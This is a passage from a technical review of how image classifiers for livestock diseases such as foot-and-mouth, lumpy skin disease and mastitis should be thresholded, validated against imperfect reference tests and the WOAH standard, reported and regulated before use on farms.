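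Tests in agriculture have often used examples that are easier to recognize as unfamiliar than a new disease would be. *Knowledge-guided multi-task learning with cascade out-of-distribution rejection for rice leaf disease diagnosis* tested its rejection system on 1,000 photographs of cats and dogs, which is little evidence of whether it would reject an unfamiliar leaf disease. *Open-Set Cattle Muzzle Identification* (2026) reports that a well-trained network's features work well for detecting cattle that aren't in its database. Muzzles are an easier case because each cow's has its own pattern, whereas two diseases can cause nearly identical sores.

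Jaspers and colleagues suggest training a system mainly on normal pictures and flagging anything that differs, though none of their 11 teams tried this. On a farm, such a system could in principle flag a disease that was absent from its training pictures, but it could not identify the disease and would probably also flag mud and old scars.

### How the costs of mistakes set the threshold

If p is the corrected probability of disease, acting on the picture is worthwhile when

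p × cost of a missed case > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

This gives a threshold of

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed case)

Missing a notifiable disease, which farmers must report by law, can be extremely expensive because the infection may spread to other farms. Valerio and Ticona cite a cost of over 60 million US dollars for India's 2022 lumpy skin disease epidemic. Neighbours bear much of the cost of a missed case, so a farmer who considers only their own losses will set the classifier's threshold for a positive result too high.

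The cost of a false alarm depends on the action it triggers. Suppose a missed case of foot-and-mouth disease costs 100,000 dollars on average (all the costs in these examples are invented). If an alarm leads to a veterinary visit and a PCR test costing 100 dollars, they are worthwhile when the probability of disease is above 0.1 percent. If it immediately stops all movement of animals off the farm, at a cost of 20,000 dollars, the threshold is 17 percent. A cow with a 7.5 percent probability of the disease should therefore get a visit and a test, but the farm should keep trading until the result arrives.

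For a network trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy animals and used where 2 percent of animals are sick, these thresholds correspond to uncorrected outputs of 4.7 and 91 percent, so the usual 50 percent cutoff would be wrong for both decisions.

Restricting movement after every alarm would be unworkable with the 95 percent classifier, because about 99 of every 100 disease-free herds of 100 cattle would have at least one false alarm. Jaspers and colleagues also warn of alarm fatigue, when people start to ignore a system that is usually wrong. A farmer who has paid for several needless visits may ignore a correct alarm.

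Deciding whether to give antibiotics requires a separate threshold, because wrong treatment does harm. If a poultry classifier mistakes Newcastle disease for salmonella, the farmer may buy antibiotics, which do nothing against a virus, while the infection spreads. Treating a healthy cow for mastitis can mean throwing away her milk until the drug has cleared, and needless treatment also encourages resistant bacteria. If a needless course costs 50 dollars and delaying treatment of a true case by a day costs 25, it is better to treat immediately when the probability of mastitis is above 67 percent and to wait for a milk test when it is lower.

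When several diseases are possible, the program should compare the expected cost of each action. The photograph in the softmax example had corrected probabilities of 8 percent for lumpy skin disease and 0.2 percent for foot-and-mouth disease. If missing lumpy skin disease costs 500 dollars and missing foot-and-mouth disease costs 100,000 dollars, doing nothing has an expected cost of about 250 dollars, of which 210 comes from foot-and-mouth disease. A 100-dollar visit is therefore worthwhile, even though the most likely label is "healthy".

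Decisions like this depend on very small probabilities being accurate. Flores and colleagues note that a classifier needs good calibration only near the threshold in use. The calibration error that Valerio and Ticona reported can't show whether the classifier is well calibrated for foot-and-mouth disease at probabilities near 0.1 percent, because it is calculated only from the probability of the chosen label, which is never below one third with three classes.

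A team would have to check the foot-and-mouth probabilities separately, which *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) calls classwise calibration. Only about one in 1,000 pictures that the classifier gives a foot-and-mouth probability near 0.1 percent should show the disease, so the check would take many thousands of pictures.

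## What validation is needed before field use?

Most of the faults described so far are much easier to find on a computer than on a farm, so validation should begin with the images a team already has. It should then move to new farms, live use and finally a trial of whether the tool has any benefit.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Data audit | Copies, labels of unknown origin, diseases that all come from one source | Whether the classifier works |
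| 2. Internal test, split by animal and farm | Whether it recognises disease in animals it has not seen | Accuracy with other cameras, breeds and labellers |
| 3. External validation on several farms | How much accuracy varies between farms | How it copes with everyday pictures and the true prevalence |
| 4. Silent field trial | Unusable pictures, false alarms per week, missed cases in normal work | What people do with the results |
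| 5. Prospective trial | Whether sick animals get help sooner, and what the false alarms cost | Changes after release |
| 6. Monitoring | Loss of accuracy over time or after an update | Cases that nobody tests |

The first two stages can take only days if the records already exist. In the internal test, the team should also train control models on low-information inputs, such as thumbnails, to see how much of the classifier's score these models can match.

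For the third stage, Kim and Kang define external validation as testing on at least one farm whose data was not used in training. One farm is the minimum, because it can show that accuracy falls on a new farm but not how often this happens. The team should report results for each farm separately, because an average can hide a poor result. If a classifier finds 95 percent of cases on four farms and 45 percent on a fifth, the average across farms is 85 percent, which doesn't match the result on any of them.

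### The silent trial

In a silent trial, the classifier runs on pictures from normal work, but its answers are hidden from farmers and veterinarians so that they treat the animals as usual. The pictures include the poor-quality ones that a curated test set leaves out. *Non-Invasive Human-Free Diagnosis Methods for Assessing Pig Welfare at Abattoirs* lists dirt splashed on the lens, blur from humidity and moving pigs as common reasons for discarding abattoir video. Sick animals that the classifier can't grade count as missed cases. If it can't grade 20 percent of the sick animals and finds 90 percent of the rest, it finds only 72 percent overall.

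Laboratory tests are expensive, but testing only the animals that the classifier flags measures its precision and not its recall. In the earlier example of 10,000 cattle, 100 of them sick, the classifier flagged 590 animals and cleared 9,410, including five sick ones, so its true recall was 95 percent. Suppose a team tests all the flagged animals and a random tenth of the cleared ones. There is a 59 percent chance that this sample contains none of the five, and the team then estimates recall at 100 percent. If it contains one, the team multiplies by ten and estimates 95 of 105, or 90 percent. If it contains two, the estimate is 83 percent.

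The estimate becomes more precise if the team tests more of the cleared animals with scores just below the threshold, where missed cases are most likely, and weights each result by the number of untested animals it represents. The sample still needs some animals with very low scores, because a classifier can give a diseased animal a very low score.

If a trial withholds the classifier's results from the treatment team, it needs an exception for notifiable diseases. Someone outside the team should see any suspected case immediately and call a veterinarian, so that a possible case of foot-and-mouth disease doesn't sit unread in a database for three months.

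### The trial of decisions and outcomes

The fifth stage compares farms that have the tool with farms that don't. The team should assign whole farms at random, because a farmer who gets an alert about one cow will probably look harder at the others. Useful outcomes include the days from first signs to diagnosis, veterinary visits, courses of antibiotics, deaths and spread to other animals. The number of farms limits the precision of the comparison. With 50 cows on each of 20 farms and a within-farm correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 cows provide about as much information as 170 independent cows.

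An accurate classifier can fail at this stage if farmers ignore it or if the veterinarian arrives after the cow has recovered. Even a mediocre classifier might succeed if it prompts farmers to check cows' feet more often. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020), known as CONSORT-AI, covers how to report randomised trials of AI interventions in human medicine, and a livestock team could use most of it.

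### What to report for each class

From the second stage onwards, readers need the same few numbers for each class. The thermal mastitis classifier of Elmaria and colleagues is one of the few livestock tools for which all of these numbers are available from a second farm. The intervals here are exact binomial intervals calculated from the published counts.

| Item | Mastitis, second farm |
|---|---|
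| Animals with and without the condition | 40 and 45 |
| Farms | 1 |
| Reference standard | California Mastitis Test |
| Recall | 24 of 40, 60% (43% to 75%) |
| Specificity | 27 of 45, 60% (44% to 74%) |
| Precision | 24 of 42, 57% (41% to 72%) |
| Calibration | Intercept −0.184, slope 0.194 |

If 10 percent of the cows in a herd were affected, instead of the 47 percent in this sample, the same recall and specificity would give a precision of 14 percent. Results for a classifier with several classes need a column for each class and the full confusion matrix, since mistaking foot-and-mouth disease for lumpy skin disease has different consequences from labelling an animal with foot-and-mouth disease as healthy.

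### When the reference standard is wrong

All of these figures treat the reference standard as correct. If it makes mistakes, a good classifier can look bad.

Suppose 5 percent of 10,000 animals have a disease, and a classifier diagnoses every animal correctly. A team evaluates it against a reference test with 90 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity.

| Animals | Reference positive | Reference negative | Total |
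|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased, all flagged by the classifier | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Healthy, all cleared by the classifier | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 925 | 9,075 | 10,000 |

The classifier flagged 450 of the 925 animals labeled diseased by the reference, so its measured sensitivity is 49 percent. The 475 apparent misses are healthy animals that the reference mislabeled. The classifier's measured specificity is 99.4 percent (9,025 of 9,075).

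The measured sensitivity of a perfect classifier equals the positive predictive value of the reference standard, so it depends heavily on prevalence. With the same reference standard, a perfect classifier would score 49 percent at 5 percent prevalence and 95 percent if half the animals were diseased. Raising the reference standard's specificity to 99 percent would increase the score at 5 percent prevalence to 83 percent. For a rare disease, a small rate of false positives in the reference standard lowers measured sensitivity more than a similar rate of missed cases.

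Errors in the reference test can also make a classifier look more accurate than it is. If the test misses a tenth of diseased animals and flags a twentieth of healthy ones, a classifier trained on its results that reproduced them exactly would make the same errors, yet score 100 percent for sensitivity and specificity when measured against that test. This risk is particularly high when one veterinarian labels both the training and the test pictures.

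Some teams retest only the animals on which the classifier and the reference standard disagree. This can raise measured accuracy but not lower it, because a retest may show that the classifier was right after all, while cases where both were wrong go undetected. Teams should also retest a random sample of the animals on which the two agreed.

### What a laboratory result proves

A laboratory test is usually a better reference than visual inspection, but it may measure something other than current disease. Kim and Kang point out that a positive PCR shows only that the sample contains the pathogen's genetic material. The animal may have no clinical disease and may not be infectious. A test can also miss an infection if the sample comes from the wrong tissue or is taken on the wrong day. Antibodies reflect past exposure or vaccination, so a vaccinated hen may have antibodies to Newcastle disease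 and normal droppings.

PCR tests also differ in how many cases they detect. The World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH), which sets international standards for animal disease testing, gives an example from African swine fever in *Validation of Diagnostic Assays for Infectious Diseases of Terrestrial Animals* (2023). Two PCR tests could both detect as few as about 14 copies of viral DNA in prepared samples, but in samples from sick pigs, one found 83 percent of cases and the other 92 percent.

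The reference standard should match what the classifier is supposed to detect. A classifier for lumpy skin disease virus infection should be checked against PCR on a suitable sample taken close to the time of the photograph, and one for active foot ulcers against a close examination of the cleaned foot. Kim and Kang recommend recording the test method, the type and time of the sample, vaccination history and clinical findings with each label.

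If the reference label is a person's judgement, at least two assessors should work independently, without seeing the classifier's answer, and the paper should report how often they agreed. One assessor isn't enough because assessors can disagree, as the five veterinarians did over lamb lungs.

Deliberately infecting animals makes the labels certain, but the strain, dose and route may produce signs unlike those seen on farms. WOAH treats sensitivity and specificity measured this way as proof of concept. Many of the Tanzanian droppings came from inoculated chickens, so the recall for Newcastle disease in that dataset is promising, but not an estimate of field performance. WOAH also rules out treating repeated samples from one experimental animal as independent, and suggests choosing one sample per animal at random.

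### Estimating accuracy without a perfect reference

Latent-class analysis estimates the accuracy of two imperfect tests at once. It treats the true disease status as unknown ("latent") and looks for the accuracies and prevalences that best explain how often the two tests agree. For one population with prevalence P, if the tests' errors are independent,

share positive on both tests = P × Se₁ × Se₂ + (1 − P) × (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂)

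The first term is the share of animals that are diseased and test positive on both tests, and the second is the share that are healthy but test positive on both. Similar equations cover the other three combinations of results. Because the four shares add up to one, each population gives three independent equations. Two populations give six, which is enough for the six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two prevalences.

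To see how this works, add a second group of 10,000 animals to the last example, with 30 percent diseased.

| Result | Group with 5% diseased | Group with 30% diseased |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 450 | 2,700 |
| Only the classifier positive | 50 | 300 |
| Only the reference positive | 475 | 350 |
| Both negative | 9,025 | 6,650 |

If the reference were perfect, the classifier's sensitivity would have to be 49 percent in the first group and 89 percent in the second. If the classifier is perfect, the reference correctly identifies 90 percent of diseased animals and 95 percent of healthy ones in both groups. Because the analysis assumes that accuracy is the same in every group, it selects the second explanation, which is the true one here.

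WOAH lists three assumptions: the populations differ in disease prevalence, each test is equally accurate in all of them, and the tests' errors are independent given the animal's true disease status. The last two may not hold for photographs. A classifier's sensitivity can differ between farms, as the earlier sections showed, and the analysis could then attribute the classifier's errors to the reference test.

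The two tests are not independent if both rely on the same visible signs. Suppose 200 of 1,000 infected cows have no lesions yet, and a veterinarian and a classifier both find the other 800 and flag no healthy cows. They agree on every animal, so the analysis estimates 100 percent sensitivity for both, but this is their sensitivity to visible lesions. Their true sensitivity to infection is 80 percent. Pairing the classifier with PCR or an antibody test is safer because those tests don't rely on visible signs.

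More elaborate models allow for dependence between tests. Bayesian versions can also include earlier findings on the reference test, as well as results from herds known to be free of the disease, which help to estimate specificity. WOAH advises getting statistical help with all these models.

### The WOAH pathway

WOAH's validation standard dates from 1996 and was last updated in May 2023 (WOAH, 2024). Neither WOAH's *Draft Resolution No. 26* (2025) nor *Draft Resolution No. 32* (2026) lists it for amendment, so the 2023 text still applies. The 2025 resolution did update a supporting chapter on statistical methods.

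The standard defines validation as establishing that a test is fit for a stated purpose. Validation has four main stages: analytical performance, diagnostic performance, reproducibility between laboratories, and use in a real programme. A test that completes the first three counts as "validated for the original intended purpose" and keeps that status only while monitoring shows that it still performs as it did.

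Validation starts with defining the classifier's purpose, because the purpose determines which errors matter. WOAH lists six common purposes for diagnostic tests, and photographs are poorly suited to several of them. Certifying an animal for trade requires a test that rarely misses an infection, but infected animals show no visible signs during the incubation period. Confirming a suspected case requires very few false positives, so laboratories normally do this. A classifier is best suited to screening, with a laboratory test after each positive result.

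The standard's examples come mostly from PCR and antibody tests. This table shows how its main requirements could apply to a classifier.

| Requirement | Laboratory test | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | At least three samples, with replicates on several days by two or more operators | New photographs of the same animals by different people |
| Analytical sensitivity | Smallest amount of the target that the test detects | Smallest lesion it detects at a given distance |
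| Analytical specificity | Samples with other infections that might cross-react | Pictures of similar-looking diseases, including some outside the class list |
| Diagnostic sensitivity and specificity | Animals of known status, like those the test will serve | The same, for each class, with no animals from the training set |
| Reproducibility | At least 20 identical blinded samples in three or more laboratories | Several users photograph the same animals with their own phones |
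| Monitoring | Control samples in every run | A fixed set of pictures, plus regular laboratory checks on new animals |

Testing a classifier's repeatability requires taking another picture of the same animal. Most classifiers give the same answer every time they process the same file, so rerunning a file can make a classifier look repeatable without testing whether it is. WOAH has a similar rule for laboratories, which must put each replicate through every step of the test instead of dividing up a half-processed sample.

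In its standard, WOAH recommends carrying the same reference samples from development into validation, so that a change of samples doesn't confuse the comparison. Following this advice literally would be harmful for an image classifier, because reusing photographs would cause leakage: a network can memorise them, whereas a PCR test can't memorise a blood sample.

Laboratory methods for monitoring a test are also poorly suited to a classifier on a farmer's phone. A laboratory includes a known positive and a known negative in each run and discards the run if either gives the wrong result, but the phone has no such control. A fixed set of pictures can check that the software still works, but not that the lens is clean or that the farmer is standing close enough.

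Validation is harder still when a classifier is updated. WOAH requires a new validation from the second stage onwards when a test's purpose changes, and recommends one for a new region or population. For minor technical changes, it accepts a side-by-side comparison of the old and new versions. A new phone model could reasonably count as a minor change, but retraining can alter every weight in the network, so it is closer to making a new test, even if the app looks the same. A company that retrains every month would need to freeze one version for each trial and report which version produced each result.

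The standard uses the likelihood ratio, the factor by which a result multiplies the odds of disease, to interpret results. Under this standard, a ratio above 10 for a positive result, or below 0.1 for a negative one, is good evidence. A classifier with 95 percent sensitivity and specificity would meet both thresholds. The mastitis classifier on its second farm would have ratios of 1.5 for a positive result and 0.67 for a negative one, so neither result should much change a farmer's estimate of whether an animal has mastitis.

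### Rules for tests used on the farm

A phone classifier is more like a point-of-care test, which people use beside the animal, than a laboratory assay. WOAH warns that such tests may be less accurate than their makers report, because of heat, humidity and differences in users' skill. The standard's diagram of the pathway adds a fifth stage for field testing them, and WOAH calls for fuller guidelines in the text. Colling (2026), in *WOAH Collaborative Centre Reports Activities 2025*, lists a separate chapter on point-of-care tests as still in development. The planned chapter covers differences between operators and exposure to changing conditions, both of which matter for photographs.

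WOAH also keeps a register of diagnostic kits that independent experts have reviewed. WOAH (2026) reported in June that the group redesigning the register would pilot an eight-page summary of validation evidence with manufacturers. Industry members found the draft scientifically sound but complex and costly to complete. The group agreed to make it easier to use without lowering the requirements, and to have manufacturers disclose which data are missing. It had not decided whether certification was worthwhile, or for which diseases.

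### Reporting checklists from human medicine

The most directly useful checklist is STARD-AI, for studies of diagnostic accuracy. Sounderajah, Guni and Liu (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, describe how more than 240 people contributed to it, and how it adds or modifies 18 items relative to the 2015 STARD list. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* has 40 numbered items. Several would expose common weaknesses in livestock papers:

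- where the data came from, including whether the team took them from an open repository, and who labelled them with what experience
- whether the animals were a consecutive, random or convenience series
- which alternative diagnoses the animals without the target disease had
- whether the people who made the reference diagnosis knew the classifier's answer
- how the team handled unclear results, and how it chose the sample size
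- whether the mix of diseases matches the population in which people will use the tool

A paper based on one of the Kaggle cattle collections could not properly answer the first of these questions, because nobody recorded who assigned the labels.

TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a similar list of 27 items for prediction models. It is better suited to a tool that estimates the chance of mastitis next week than to one that identifies a disease in an image. Both lists concern reporting, so a bad study can satisfy every item if it is reported honestly.

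PROBAST+AI is a tool for judging whether a study's design is likely to have biased its results. According to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, a review that applied it, the tool has 34 questions, 16 about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. The questions cover the participants and data, the inputs, the outcome and the analysis. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* reports that the analysis questions cover sample size, missing data, leakage and overfitting, among other things. A study like that of Senthilkumar and colleagues, who used the same pictures to choose among ten networks and to report their scores, would probably do badly on the analysis questions.

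### Who has to approve a tool?

In much of the world, a company can sell a livestock image classifier without showing any of this evidence to a regulator. The US Food and Drug Administration has authority over animal devices but does not require approval before sale. The US Department of Agriculture licenses veterinary biologics, including test kits made with antibodies or antigens, but a program that analyses photographs contains neither.

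The European Union's Medical Device Regulation covers only devices for people, and the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, does not list animal diagnosis among its high-risk uses. Member states can set stricter rules. For example, WOAH notes that Germany requires authorisation for point-of-care tests that detect notifiable animal diseases, though a photograph app may not count as such a test.

The United Kingdom's medical device rules also cover devices for people rather than animals. The Veterinary Surgeons Act 1966 may matter more, because it largely reserves the diagnosis of animal disease to registered veterinary surgeons. An app that refers farmers to a vet carries less legal risk than one that names a disease.

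India defines medical devices more broadly. A 2020 notice included software intended to diagnose disease in people or animals. On that wording, a company selling a classifier for lumpy skin disease would come under the national drug regulator, the Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation.

Where no regulator checks a tool before sale, the buyer has to ask for the validation evidence. A cooperative or veterinary service is better able to do this than a farmer with 12 cows.

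### How far have existing tools got?

Few livestock image tools have published results beyond the third stage. The review of abattoir methods for pigs found 102 eligible articles, 19 of them on imaging and computer vision. It rated convolutional networks as highly practical because they can run in real time, but found no method that was both highly practical and widely implemented.

The Italian pneumonia network's test on the slaughter line was close to a silent trial, and the digital dermatitis app ran live on cows' feet. CattleEye, the commercial lameness system, is furthest along in validation, with two large evaluations on working farms.

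These studies all compared the tool's answers with a person's. None compared farms with and without the tool, so they don't show whether the tool led to lame cows being treated sooner.

### What if there is no veterinarian?

Strict validation delays farmers' access to a classifier that could help them. Where one extension officer serves thousands of farmers, as in Tanzania, a farmer without an app often relies on a guess, a neighbour's advice or a packet of antibiotics. Even an imperfect classifier could improve on that. On this view, the fair comparison is with what farmers do now, and requiring laboratory accuracy denies help to the people who have least.

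Accuracy still matters when the tool is used only to prompt a visit or a laboratory sample. This commonly proposed restriction is sensible because a wrong answer then leads to an unnecessary visit or test rather than a course of the wrong drug.

False alerts take up the veterinary officer's time. Suppose one officer serves 10,000 farmers, who each photograph one healthy animal a month. A classifier with 95 percent specificity would produce 500 false alerts a month, or about 25 every working day. At 99 percent, there would still be about five a day. False alerts do the most harm where veterinary help is scarcest, because they take visits away from sick animals.

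The second is false reassurance. Suppose farmers without an app would seek help for 70 of every 100 sick cows, and an app flags 60. If farmers seek help whenever either they or the app suspects disease, and the two err independently, they seek help for 88. If they rely only on the app, they seek help for 60. An alert-only tool should therefore never display "healthy". It can display a message that it found no reason for an alert and that a worried farmer should call anyway. Pranta's poultry tool, which lets farmers act on a confident prediction without a veterinarian, would not meet this condition.

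WOAH's standard lets authorities provisionally recognise a test in an emergency, for a minor species, or when no other test exists. The test needs good analytical results, preliminary estimates of sensitivity and specificity from a small set of well-characterised samples, and a check in at least two institutes. Its developers must keep adding samples, ideally to a deadline. WOAH (2026) described work on minimum requirements that authorities could use to validate kits in places with little or no regulation.

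The same approach would suit an alert-only classifier. The audit, the grouped test and external validation on several farms should come before any release, because they are quicker than a field trial and would catch a tool that relies on gloves or barn floors rather than signs of disease. A short silent trial should follow, mainly to count the false alerts that the local service would have to handle. The outcome trial can then run during the release. If there are 12 districts and enough staff to start two a month, the team can randomise the order and compare districts that have the tool with those still waiting. Every district would get the tool within six months, and the team can use laboratory tests on a sample of flagged and cleared animals to decide whether to continue.
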